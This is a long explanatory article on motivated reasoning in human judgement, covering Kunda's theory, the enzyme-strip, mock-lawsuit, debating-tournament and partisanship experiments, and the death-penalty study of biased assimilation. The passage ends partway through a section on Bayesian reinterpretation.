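# Motivated reasoning and the limits of seeing one's own unflattering motives

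## What motivated reasoning is and why it is hard to notice

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists have run most of the experiments on it, economists have built models of it, and philosophers wrote about the related subject of self-deception long before either. In typical examples, heavy coffee drinkers find fault with a study that links caffeine to disease, and supporters of a beaten team attribute the loss to bad luck. These people can generally give reasons, some of them good, and sincerely believe that those reasons convinced them.

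*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, opens with a passage from Francis Bacon's *Novum Organon* of 1620. Bacon wrote that once people have settled on an opinion, they make everything else agree with it and overlook counterexamples or explain them away. He allowed that they might have settled on it either because it was already the accepted view or because it pleased them. Psychologists still argue about how to tell those two cases apart.

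### Kunda's account

Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, gave the concept of motivated reasoning its modern form. In the 1970s, critics had nearly discredited the idea by arguing that every supposed demonstration of it could be explained without motives. People reach flattering conclusions, they said, because those conclusions look plausible given what they already believe. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) responded by explaining how a wish could influence reasoning and gathering the experiments that the critics' account explained poorly.

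Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach whichever conclusion is true, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular one. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any answer more attractive, for instance by warning people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People who get this warning rely less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they grade essays. The warning has to come before people read the material. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave it after they had read the material but before they judged it, it made no difference.

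Wanting to be accurate does not always help either. Kunda suspected that when someone wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, the wish to be accurate could make the bias worse, because thinking harder also produces more arguments for the answer they want. In 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

The most important part of Kunda's account is that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. People have made a real effort to justify the belief, but they do not realise that their wish to believe it shaped which facts and rules came to mind.

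An experiment that Kunda ran with William Klein shows how motives can bias judgment and how evidence limits that bias. Participants expected to play a history trivia game and watched another person get a perfect score on sample questions. Some expected that person to be their partner, others their opponent. Those expecting a partner rated the person as better at history. Those expecting an opponent still rated the person above average, because a perfect score was hard to ignore, but they discounted it. Compared with the first group, they thought the average student would do better at the game and that luck played a larger part in it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but the participants who had a motive to hold them held them more strongly.

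The effect can vanish when people have no information they could use to justify the conclusion they want. In several studies, people who expected to go on a date with someone, or to work with them, came to like that person more. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida repeated the test but gave participants only a little information, such as favourite foods and colours. White men who expected to date a white woman then rated her no more highly than men who expected a short chat. Kunda suggests that this information was too thin to support a case for liking anybody. Her explanation fits her account well, but she offered it after the fact.

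### Four places where a wish can enter

What people want to believe can affect their reasoning before they weigh any evidence, by influencing what they read and whom they ask. People generally prefer information that agrees with them. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found this preference, and a study that found it in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. But the strength of the preference varies considerably, and people sometimes seek out opposing views in order to rebut them. Since a partisan might do either, reading habits alone are poor evidence of motive.

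Motivation can also bias memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. The students who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted behaviour, and in a second study such students recalled it faster. In another experiment, people who had heard that brushing their teeth was bad for their health recalled having brushed less often in recent weeks. But the effect is probably modest in general. The pooled evidence that Hutmacher and colleagues review shows only a small advantage for welcome information in memory, with large differences between studies.

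A wish can also affect when people stop looking for evidence and how much proof they ask for. In 1991, the American psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the difference in proof as two questions. People ask "can I believe it?" about a claim they like, and "must I believe it?" about one they dislike. The first standard is easy to meet because almost any claim has something in its favour, and the second is hard to meet because almost any evidence has a flaw. Someone who switches between the two may still apply each one conscientiously.

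Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested both ideas in experiments published in 1992 as *Motivated Skepticism*. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, on the website Decision Science News, reproduces the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiments. Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. The researchers told some participants that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence.

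People for whom green was good news waited much longer before accepting that the strip would not change. Ditto and Lopez also reported that people with the bad result were more likely to test themselves again and rated the test as less accurate. The longer wait shows that people keep searching while the answer is unwelcome, and the lower rating shows that they require stronger evidence for bad news.

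This result can also be explained without motivation. Students mostly expect to be healthy, so a bad result would surprise them, and it is sensible to double-check a surprise. Kunda had raised this point against two earlier enzyme studies, in which people with the supposed deficiency rated it as less serious and the test as less accurate. Another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments partly avoids this problem because it had nothing to do with the participants' health. Participants judged a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time, and the cards showed the student doing badly. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

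A later experiment, *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, shows more exactly how motivation affects when people stop gathering evidence. Participants could sample as much evidence as they wanted and earned money for accuracy, yet they took fewer samples before reaching a desirable conclusion than an undesirable one. The researchers fitted a model that treats a judgement as a running tally of evidence, which ends when it reaches one of two thresholds. When participants wanted one conclusion to be true, the tally started closer to that conclusion's threshold and also moved towards it faster as evidence came in.

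Economists have a compact way to write down the net effect. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a motivated reasoner behaves like someone who has received one extra piece of evidence that does not exist. Start with the person's prior belief, meaning how probable they hold a claim to be before the new evidence arrives. The evidence has a likelihood ratio: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. With beliefs written as odds, the model comes to

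log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + motive term

The motive term grows with how much the person wants the claim to be true rather than false, and it is zero for someone who does not care. Suppose two people start at even odds, then see evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false. Both should end up at 33 per cent. If one of them wants the claim to be true, and the wish counts as much as evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true, that person ends up at 50 per cent. If the other wants just as strongly for the claim to be false, that person ends up at 20 per cent. The first person's wish has cancelled the evidence, while the second person has moved further than the evidence warrants. The paper's title cautions that a conclusion can be good news for somebody without setting off motivated reasoning.

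### Credit for success, excuses for failure

The most familiar case is how people explain their own successes and failures. A student credits hard work for passing an exam but blames unfair questions for failing one. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution. It is one form of self-serving bias, the broader tendency to judge causes, fairness or evidence in ways that favour one's own interests or self-image. In 1990, Kunda described the evidence for self-serving attribution as considerable, and noted that the tendency to take credit for success was stronger than the tendency to deny blame for failure.

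In a 2004 meta-analysis of 266 studies, Amy Mezulis and colleagues found an average gap of 0.96 standard deviations between how people explained good events and how they explained bad ones. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Motive may not explain the whole gap, since someone who usually passes exams has fair grounds for treating a pass as typical and a failure as bad luck.

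### Lying, honest error and self-deception

Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what they say. Paying people for correct answers is a useful way to check which is happening, because people who were only saying what suited them should then say what they actually believe. In the sampling experiment, payment did not remove the bias.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning, because the two feel the same from the inside. A motivated reasoner's judgement should shift if they wanted a different answer, whereas someone who simply misreads a table would misread it whichever answer they hoped for. Kunda looked for this kind of shift in a 1987 study in which people read an article saying that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably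 heard the same things about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

Self-deception, as many philosophers use the word, requires that a person know or suspect the truth at some level and avoid it. The caffeine drinkers need not have suspected the truth. They only had to be a little quicker to see what was wrong with the article. People can deceive themselves through motivated reasoning, but motivated reasoning does not require a hidden part of the mind that knows better.

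The legal scholar Dan Kahan stresses in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that, in motivated reasoning, needs and goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that some studies have found this in expert scientists.

### Why the wish leaves no trace

Suppose a manager has turned down a job applicant, partly because the applicant would have been a rival. On Kunda's account, the wish to avoid a rival might lead the manager to ask whether the applicant is unsuitable and search memory for an answer. People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they care about the outcome. In one study Kunda describes, participants asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than participants asked whether they were introverted. In the same way, the manager remembers a vague reply in the interview and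 a gap in the CV. Both are real and are sound reasons for rejecting the applicant, so the manager stops searching.

If a colleague now asks why the applicant did not get the job, the manager will mention the vague reply and the gap. That is an honest answer, and the rivalry is nowhere in it. The wish affected which question came up and when the search ended, and neither of those is a reason that the manager could find by going back over the decision. The good reference that never came to mind is no help either, since people do not feel the absence of a memory they have not looked for. Introspection, looking into one's own thoughts and feelings to learn what one believes or why one acted, will therefore turn up the reasons and miss the selection. (Kunda admitted that the evidence for this kind of biased search was mostly indirect, and called the case "by no means ironclad".)

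Two moral philosophers had described much of this in the eighteenth century. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, preached on self-deceit, using King David as his example. David hears a story about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, and angrily declares that the man deserves to die, without realizing that he has done much the same by taking another man's wife and having the husband killed. Butler thought David's sense of justice was sound and failed only when it came to himself. He advised imagining someone else in one's own place and judging that person's conduct. Immanuel Kant was more pessimistic, and held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers one's secret motives, so an act that seems to come from duty may really have come from self-love.

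Both the philosophers and the psychologists may have overstated how blind people are to their own bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo found in 2023 that people mostly recognize their bias when they are biased for moral reasons. Their participants endorsed morally desirable claims, and felt justified in doing so, even when they thought they lacked the evidence. This may be the easiest kind of bias to admit, because the motive is flattering. Envy and self-interest are harder to admit, and surveys find that people generally rate themselves as less biased than others (the bias blind spot), which some psychologists attribute to the heavy weight people put on their own introspection (the introspection illusion).

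### What researchers still dispute

Hutmacher and colleagues accept that motivated reasoning exists, and studies have repeatedly found the basic effect across different topics and methods. Their complaint is that after decades of work, researchers are still unsure exactly what they have found.

Part of the disagreement is about which wishes bias reasoning. A coffee drinker might resist bad news about coffee because it would spoil the pleasure, or because being a coffee drinker has become part of who they are. Some theorists think a threat to identity causes every case of motivated reasoning. But experiments have found something similar in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self, although the researchers who ran them are not sure the same mechanism is at work.

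A second dispute is about how people process unwelcome evidence. They may apply different rules to it, apply the same rules with more effort, or do both. Some researchers also report that people revise their beliefs more readily after good news than after bad, but critics reply that the experimental designs alone could produce that pattern.

Another problem, known since the 1970s, is that people's wishes and prior beliefs usually point the same way. Experiments also cannot settle whether it is reasonable to look harder at evidence against one's own opinion. Someone with good grounds for the opinion may be right to do so. On a stricter view, people should judge a study's quality without regard to whether its result is welcome. Hutmacher and colleagues ask researchers to say which standard they are using before they call anybody irrational.

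In any particular case, it helps to ask separately whether a motive influenced the judgement, whether the person noticed, and whether anything corrected the bias. To test for a motive's influence, researchers need to compare people who have the same evidence but opposing interests, preferably assigned by chance. They have to measure awareness separately, because people can know they are biased or worry about a bias they don't have. Good intentions seem unlikely to correct the bias. In a 1984 study that Kunda cites, Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to be objective and unbiased when evaluating research on a subject they had views about, and the instruction had no effect. The bias disappeared when the researchers instead asked people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

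## Arguing for a side chosen by lot

Lawyers tend to believe in their clients' cases, and campaigners in their campaigns, but this is weak evidence of motivated reasoning because people often pick the side they already agreed with. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. The two groups then start with the same opinions on average, so any later disagreement between them cannot come from what they thought before. For this reason, the legal scholar McAdams (1998), reviewing economic experiments on legal questions, calls random assignment the essence of a true experiment.

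### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

In the early 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, turned a real Texas case into a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Participants worked in pairs, with one randomly assigned to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps, and each knew the other had them too. A Texas judge who had read the same material had decided on an award of $30,560, which the participants did not learn until the end.

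The economist David Autor describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Before bargaining, each participant wrote down the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair, and a best guess at the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus. Neither side saw the other's figures. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, explains that a plaintiff who expected the defendant to see the number would have had a reason to inflate it.

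The defendant then received $10 in real money, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1. The pair had 30 minutes to agree, split into six rounds. At the end of each round both sides submitted a bid, and if the bids overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. If not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A pair that never agreed had to accept the judge's award, and by then each side had lost $25,000 in fees.

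Since both sides lose money by holding out, it is odd that any pair fails to settle. Landeo describes a standard explanation, which the legal economist Steven Shavell set out in 1982. A case goes to trial when

plaintiff's expected award − defendant's expected award ≥ both sides' legal costs added together

Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award $50,000 and the defendant expects $20,000. Before the first round, going to the judge would cost each of them $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff should accept anything above $25,000 and the defendant should be willing to pay up to $45,000. After three failed rounds, each has already spent $15,000 and can save only the remaining $10,000 by settling. The plaintiff now wants at least $40,000 and the defendant will pay at most $30,000, so they can no longer agree on a settlement, even though neither has changed their mind about the case.

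Models like Shavell's allowed the two sides to expect different awards, but they did not assume that each side's error would favour itself. The errors did run that way in the first study of the mock lawsuit, published in 1993 with 160 participants. Plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put the fair settlement $17,710 higher. (*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) gives these figures in a table of earlier results, for comparison with its own study of debaters.) The pairs whose expectations differed most were also the most likely to end up in front of the judge.

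Combativeness could also explain that last finding. A combative person might both expect to win and bargain hard, and the hard bargaining, rather than the optimism, would then prevent a settlement. Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer therefore ran the lawsuit again and changed only the point at which people learned which side they were on.

### Learning the side after reading the file

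In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some of the 94 participants learned their role before opening the file. The others read the file, wrote down both estimates, and learned their role just before bargaining. From then on everyone had the same incentives. If combative people simply bargain badly, the order should not have mattered.

Pairs who had known their roles from the start disagreed more. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates was about $25,500 wider for the judge's award and about $26,000 wider for a fair settlement. Landeo reports that these pairs also settled less often and took longer when they did. After bargaining, participants rated how much weight a judge would give to sixteen arguments, eight for each side. Those who had read the file as plaintiff or defendant were more inclined to favour their own side's arguments.

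The settlement rates are more telling than the difference in the estimates. People who had not yet learned their role had no side to favour, so their guesses could differ only by chance. Once bargaining began, they wanted to win just as much as the others, yet they found it easier to agree. Autor says the researchers hypothesised that reading evidence in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate already made. He also notes that when people had learned their roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for the gap between the two sides' estimates. This fits the idea that the biased estimates caused the failed settlements.

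A later replication supports part of this. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis found that the new data fitted no effect better than the original effect. The difference in beliefs held up better. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, it fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and from 0.93 to 0.39 for the judge's award. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role early. It seems safe to say that taking a side biases people's estimates, but how many settlements this prevents is less certain.

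People in real disputes don't usually draw lots for sides. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side listed the school districts it considered comparable to its own, and the researchers found a self-serving bias in judgements of fairness and a link between that bias and strikes. But Autor points out to his students that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that some third factor may have affected both the lists and the strikes. The lawsuit experiments are less realistic but don't have these problems.

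### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Biased Judgments* the bias was smaller when people learned their role late, but this can't be used as a remedy, because someone who has been in a motorcycle accident knows from the start whether they were on the motorcycle. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) looked for a correction that would work on people who already knew their side. Earlier researchers had reduced other biases, such as overconfidence, by having people list arguments against their own judgement, and the three tried something similar.

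They used the same lawsuit, this time with 98 business students whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation course. Everyone knew their role before reading about the case. Half the pairs then read a short text explaining that disputants often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's ruling surprises them. Plaintiffs tend to get less than they expected, and defendants tend to have to pay more. The text asked these students to think about and list the weaknesses in their own case.

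| | No instruction (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's guess at the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of rounds to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the instruction and only one with it. The remaining gap of $4,676 between the two sides' guesses was small enough to be due to chance. The instruction also seems to have made disagreement less of an obstacle to settling. Pairs with wider gaps took longer to settle only if they had not listed weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues concluded that people neglect or discount the evidence against their own side unless something makes them concentrate on it.

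An earlier experiment by the same group counts against the possibility that people simply adjusted their estimates because the text told them which way they were likely to be wrong. A plaintiff who read that plaintiffs expect too much, for example, could have knocked off a few thousand dollars without thinking further about the case. In the earlier experiment, the researchers told disputants about the bias but did not ask for a list, and neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement changed. These disputants expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think that they were immune.

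The list's focus on the case may help, because a defendant can write down that a witness contradicts them without admitting that they are biased. The lists were also private, so people could be honest without revealing anything to the other side.

Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would have the same effect. A litigant who loses can always blame an unfair judge, and would probably have to lose many times before suspecting their own judgement. They suggested that courts could ask for a list of weaknesses at the settlement conferences they already hold, which would cost very little. But they had tested the idea on 49 pairs of students, all arguing over the same accident. The result may not hold in real disputes, where defendants may care about discouraging future lawsuits, for example, and litigants usually bargain through lawyers.

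### Debating tournaments

Competitive debaters practise constantly and care a great deal about winning, whereas business students have little practice in arguing a case and little at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. At such tournaments, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign teams to propose or oppose it. Debaters then have fifteen minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, for a debate that lasts about an hour.

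Because the draw is a routine and public part of the competition, debaters know that it has no bearing on the merits of the motion. By contrast, if an experimenter asks somebody to argue for a policy, that person might suspect that the experimenter thinks the policy is good.

The researchers measured three things just before and just after each debate. In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement.

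- For factual beliefs, debaters gave the probability that a statement was true. The statement for this motion was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. That would have been a convenient fact for the proposers.
- For confidence, they estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out their own debate meant that a debater's faith in their own skill did not affect the answer.
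- For attitudes, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, in this case a group that campaigned for free movement.

Accurate answers to the first two questions improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize, which at the in-person tournaments was 30 euros.

At the start of the tournament, before the draw, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, proposers and opponents differed by about 7 percentage points in their factual beliefs and 6 points in their predictions of which side would win elsewhere. Each group favoured the side it had drawn, but their donations hardly differed.

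These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation for factual beliefs and for confidence. The average in seven earlier laboratory studies, including the lawsuit ones, was 0.87 standard deviations. Averaged over all three measures, the effect at the tournaments was about a fifth of that. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects were larger because researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed and journals prefer to publish large effects. The topic did make a difference among the debaters. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, and on several other motions it was close to zero.

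An hour of hearing the other side did not bring the two groups together. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed from about 7 points to 5, which could be chance. The gap in confidence went from 7 points to 8, though the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments. A small gap in donations became detectable. The study was too small to rule out a modest narrowing or widening, but a large change is unlikely.

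At the online tournaments, debaters could name an average of 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it, so they had not simply ignored their opponents. The debate did reduce political disagreement about the facts. Before it, debaters whose politics suited the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that political disagreement faded because nobody was defending their own politics for that hour, and many people were arguing against them. Everyone was still defending the side they had drawn. The effect on factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large at the end of the online tournaments' qualifying rounds as it had been straight after the debates, even though most of the debaters had argued about other motions by then.

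Money didn't make much difference either. At the online tournaments the researchers offered a prize of 5 euros on some questions and 50 euros on others. The bias on factual questions was about the same size for both prizes. The bias in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, but debaters varied so much that this might have been luck. But even the larger prize gave debaters only a weak reason to correct themselves. The adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to argue, won the prize 69 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the debaters, so being biased on a 50-euro question cost a debater about 2 euros on average. The result shows that the effect persists under ordinary incentives, but people might behave differently if a mistake could ruin them.

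Debaters with more years of practice than average showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but were just as biased in their confidence that their side had the better case.

The adjudicators, most of whom had been debaters themselves, expected this bias. Before the online debates, the researchers asked them to predict the average answers on each side. They predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts (the actual gap was 7.8) and 7.7 points on confidence (the actual gap was 7.2). So people in the debating world can predict the bias in others, but these predictions don't show whether debaters notice it in their own answers while preparing a speech.

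Part of the bias comes from how people prepare. On average, debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the effect on confidence. Debaters could have allowed for the imbalance by remembering that they had found more arguments for their side because they had spent fifteen minutes looking for them, but most did not allow for it enough.

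### Supporting a party and arguing a case

People who argue for a policy usually belong to the party that supports it, so it is hard to tell whether arguing or party membership is affecting their judgement. The political scientist Andrew Little and the economist Salvatore Nunnari tested the two effects separately. Their paper, *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), reports two experiments, each with about 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans recruited online.

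Both experiments rely on the fact that the order of the evidence should not affect a rational person's final opinion. In log odds, each independent piece of evidence adds its own log likelihood ratio, and the sum is the same whichever piece comes first. Suppose a person learns that their party supports a proposal, and also reads a reason to oppose it. If they trust the party, they may give its support a lot of weight without being biased. But if hearing about the party first makes them skim over the reason, the reason will count for less than if they had read it first. If final opinions differ depending on the order, that is a sign that something other than the evidence is affecting them.

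The first experiment used six real proposals that American states had put to a vote, such as a 2024 Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants learned that two politicians from one party supported the proposal and two from the other opposed it, and they read a short reason for or against it. Little and Nunnari chose at random which party appeared as the supporter, whether the reason was for or against, and which of the two came first.

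Participants' stated probability of voting for the proposal was about 12 percentage points higher when its supporters came from their own party rather than the other party. Reading a reason in favour instead of one against raised it by only 5.5 points. Participants also found a reason about 10 points more persuasive, on a scale of 100, when it agreed with their initial view. People who sincerely think that their party is usually right would also produce patterns like these, which researchers have often taken as evidence of motivated reasoning.

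Hearing about the party first did not make its support count for more. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and Little and Nunnari could rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Participants also remembered welcome and unwelcome reasons about equally well, whichever order they came in.

The second experiment gave participants no information about parties. The researchers randomly assigned them to write an argument for or against each of three proposals. Participants could win a bonus if the researchers judged their argument more persuasive than another participant's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others only afterwards.

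This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Among those who learned it afterward, people who argued for the proposal were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 points.

A wish not to contradict what they had just written might partly explain the first gap, but it does not easily explain why the gap was almost 5 points wider for people who had known their side in advance, since everybody had just written an argument. Some of the widening happened during the reading. Participants reported their opinion after each piece of information, and those who knew they would argue for the proposal gradually moved away from those who knew they would argue against it. Little and Nunnari estimate that this accounts for about half of the order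 effect, though they had not planned that test in advance. The planned tests of memory found only small differences, which could have been due to chance.

The two experiments together suggest that having to make a case biases people's reading more than supporting a party does. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Although the first experiment had a large sample, it used only proposals that neither party had made its own, because it could not otherwise have shown honest endorsements from both. Opinions about abortion or immigration may work differently. The method also cannot detect a wish that shaped somebody's opinion before the experiment began.

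The second experiment leaves a different doubt, because knowing which side one must argue might help a reader pick out the relevant material without any wish to believe it. People understand and remember a text better when they know what it is for. In a 1972 study, readers recalled vague sentences about sorting things into groups much better if they knew beforehand that the subject was laundry. Little and Nunnari mention a 2025 study by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand that makes this explanation more plausible. In that study, paying people to attend to certain information had a similar effect on their beliefs to giving them a side to argue.

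### Do people deceive themselves in order to persuade others?

To explain effects like these, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it made people better at persuading others. People who believe what they are saying are more convincing than liars, who risk giving themselves away through nervousness and other signs of strain. On this theory, people should start to believe a claim when they have a reason to make others believe it.

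Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in 2019 with 688 participants who had taken an intelligence test. Some knew that they would later have to convince other people that they had done well. Those participants were about 6 percentage points more confident in their results than the others, even though they could earn money for being accurate. This is what the theory predicts, since they knew they would have to persuade others before they formed the belief.

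The theory also requires that believing a position helps people persuade others of it. The debating tournaments made it possible to test this, because the draw gave some debaters a side they already half believed in and others a side they did not. Debaters whose factual beliefs at the start of the tournament suited their side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators. The difference was only marginally significant, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it no more than indicative.

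They also point out that their data fit a simpler account, in which people convince themselves by accident. Someone who has to argue a case looks for arguments on that side, finds them, and doesn't allow for having looked only there. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, which holds that human reasoning developed for persuading other people, also treats self-persuasion as a by-product. Zhang and Rand's result points to the simpler account too. If merely paying people to look at certain information moves their beliefs about as far as giving them a case to argue, then beliefs can shift without self-deception.

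Self-persuasion can also cost money, as it did in the mock lawsuit, where both sides' optimism led to legal fees. A defender of the persuasion theory can reply that a bargainer who sincerely expects to win at trial will turn down low offers, and that an opponent who knows this may have to offer more. Landeo describes a 2002 economic model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which bias in the person receiving an offer has this effect, but also makes a settlement less likely. Whether the bias benefited our ancestors would depend on how often it got them a better offer and how often it led to a fight, and none of these experiments can establish that.

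John Wentworth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to the idea that motivated reasoning exists because it helped people negotiate with each other. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?* he gives the example of playing a computer game at ten in the evening when he knows he ought to go to bed. He tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't hurt, though there is nobody else to persuade. In other cases there is an audience, but the self-deception makes things worse. People who have done something wrong often make up a story in which they are blameless, when an apology would have served them better.

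Wentworth allows that the theory fits some cases. Someone who stays talking for two hours when they had promised to pick up their partner will find it easier to defend the choice if they believe it was justified. But he objects that nobody would have predicted the computer game or the missing apology from the theory. A theory explains very little if it can be stretched to say that the game player is rehearsing excuses for an imaginary audience. The saliva strip experiment shows the same difficulty under more controlled conditions. People waited longer for the strip to change when they wanted it to, though they had no obvious reason to persuade anybody of anything.

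Wentworth argues that evolution could have left motivated reasoning in place even if it did our ancestors no good, because human intelligence is recent in evolutionary terms and still full of faults. He suggests that people have an old planning system, which looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that considers the long term and what other people will think. The old system still tries different outputs until one leads to something pleasant. Some of those outputs are now thoughts, such as "this turn isn't a natural stopping point", and the ones that satisfy the newer system keep the game going. Motivated reasoning would then be a side effect of acquiring a second planner that was useful overall.

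Wentworth says his objection would stand even if this sketch were wrong. One reader who replied to the essay argued that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because any mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid unpleasant ones. The same reader doubted that only humans do it, and asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse does. Another reader pointed to gamblers who believe their next lottery ticket is a good bet. The old planner gains nothing from that belief in the short term, unless the belief itself is pleasant.

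## Partisans judging evidence about politics

Little and Nunnari's participants read about a proposal differently when they had a case to argue, but not when they learned which party supported it. This goes against the common view that partisans judge political evidence unfairly because they want their own side to be right. Much of the support for that view comes from an experiment on the death penalty, published in 1979.

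### Two studies of the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people with strong, opposing opinions respond to the same mixed evidence. They picked 48 students from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Half firmly supported capital punishment and thought it deterred murder, and the other half firmly opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not.

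One of the invented studies compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for the better method could not alone explain a preference for one finding.

The students first saw a card with only the result, and rated how much it had changed their opinion. They then read about the method and criticisms of it, and rated the study on scales from −8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the averages.

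| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each preferred the study that agreed with them, although opponents did not think much of either. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Two studies that should have roughly cancelled out seemed to have driven the groups apart.

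When the students had seen only the result cards, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said their views had moved with the evidence. Even the opponents moved 0.4 points towards the death penalty after seeing a finding of deterrence. Once they had read about the study's method and the criticisms of it, the opponents said the same study had left them more opposed than before.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

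### The same ratings without a motive

Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, people with different prior beliefs should rate the same study differently even if they have no preference about the answer. So the students' ratings alone do not show that a wish to be right about the death penalty influenced them.

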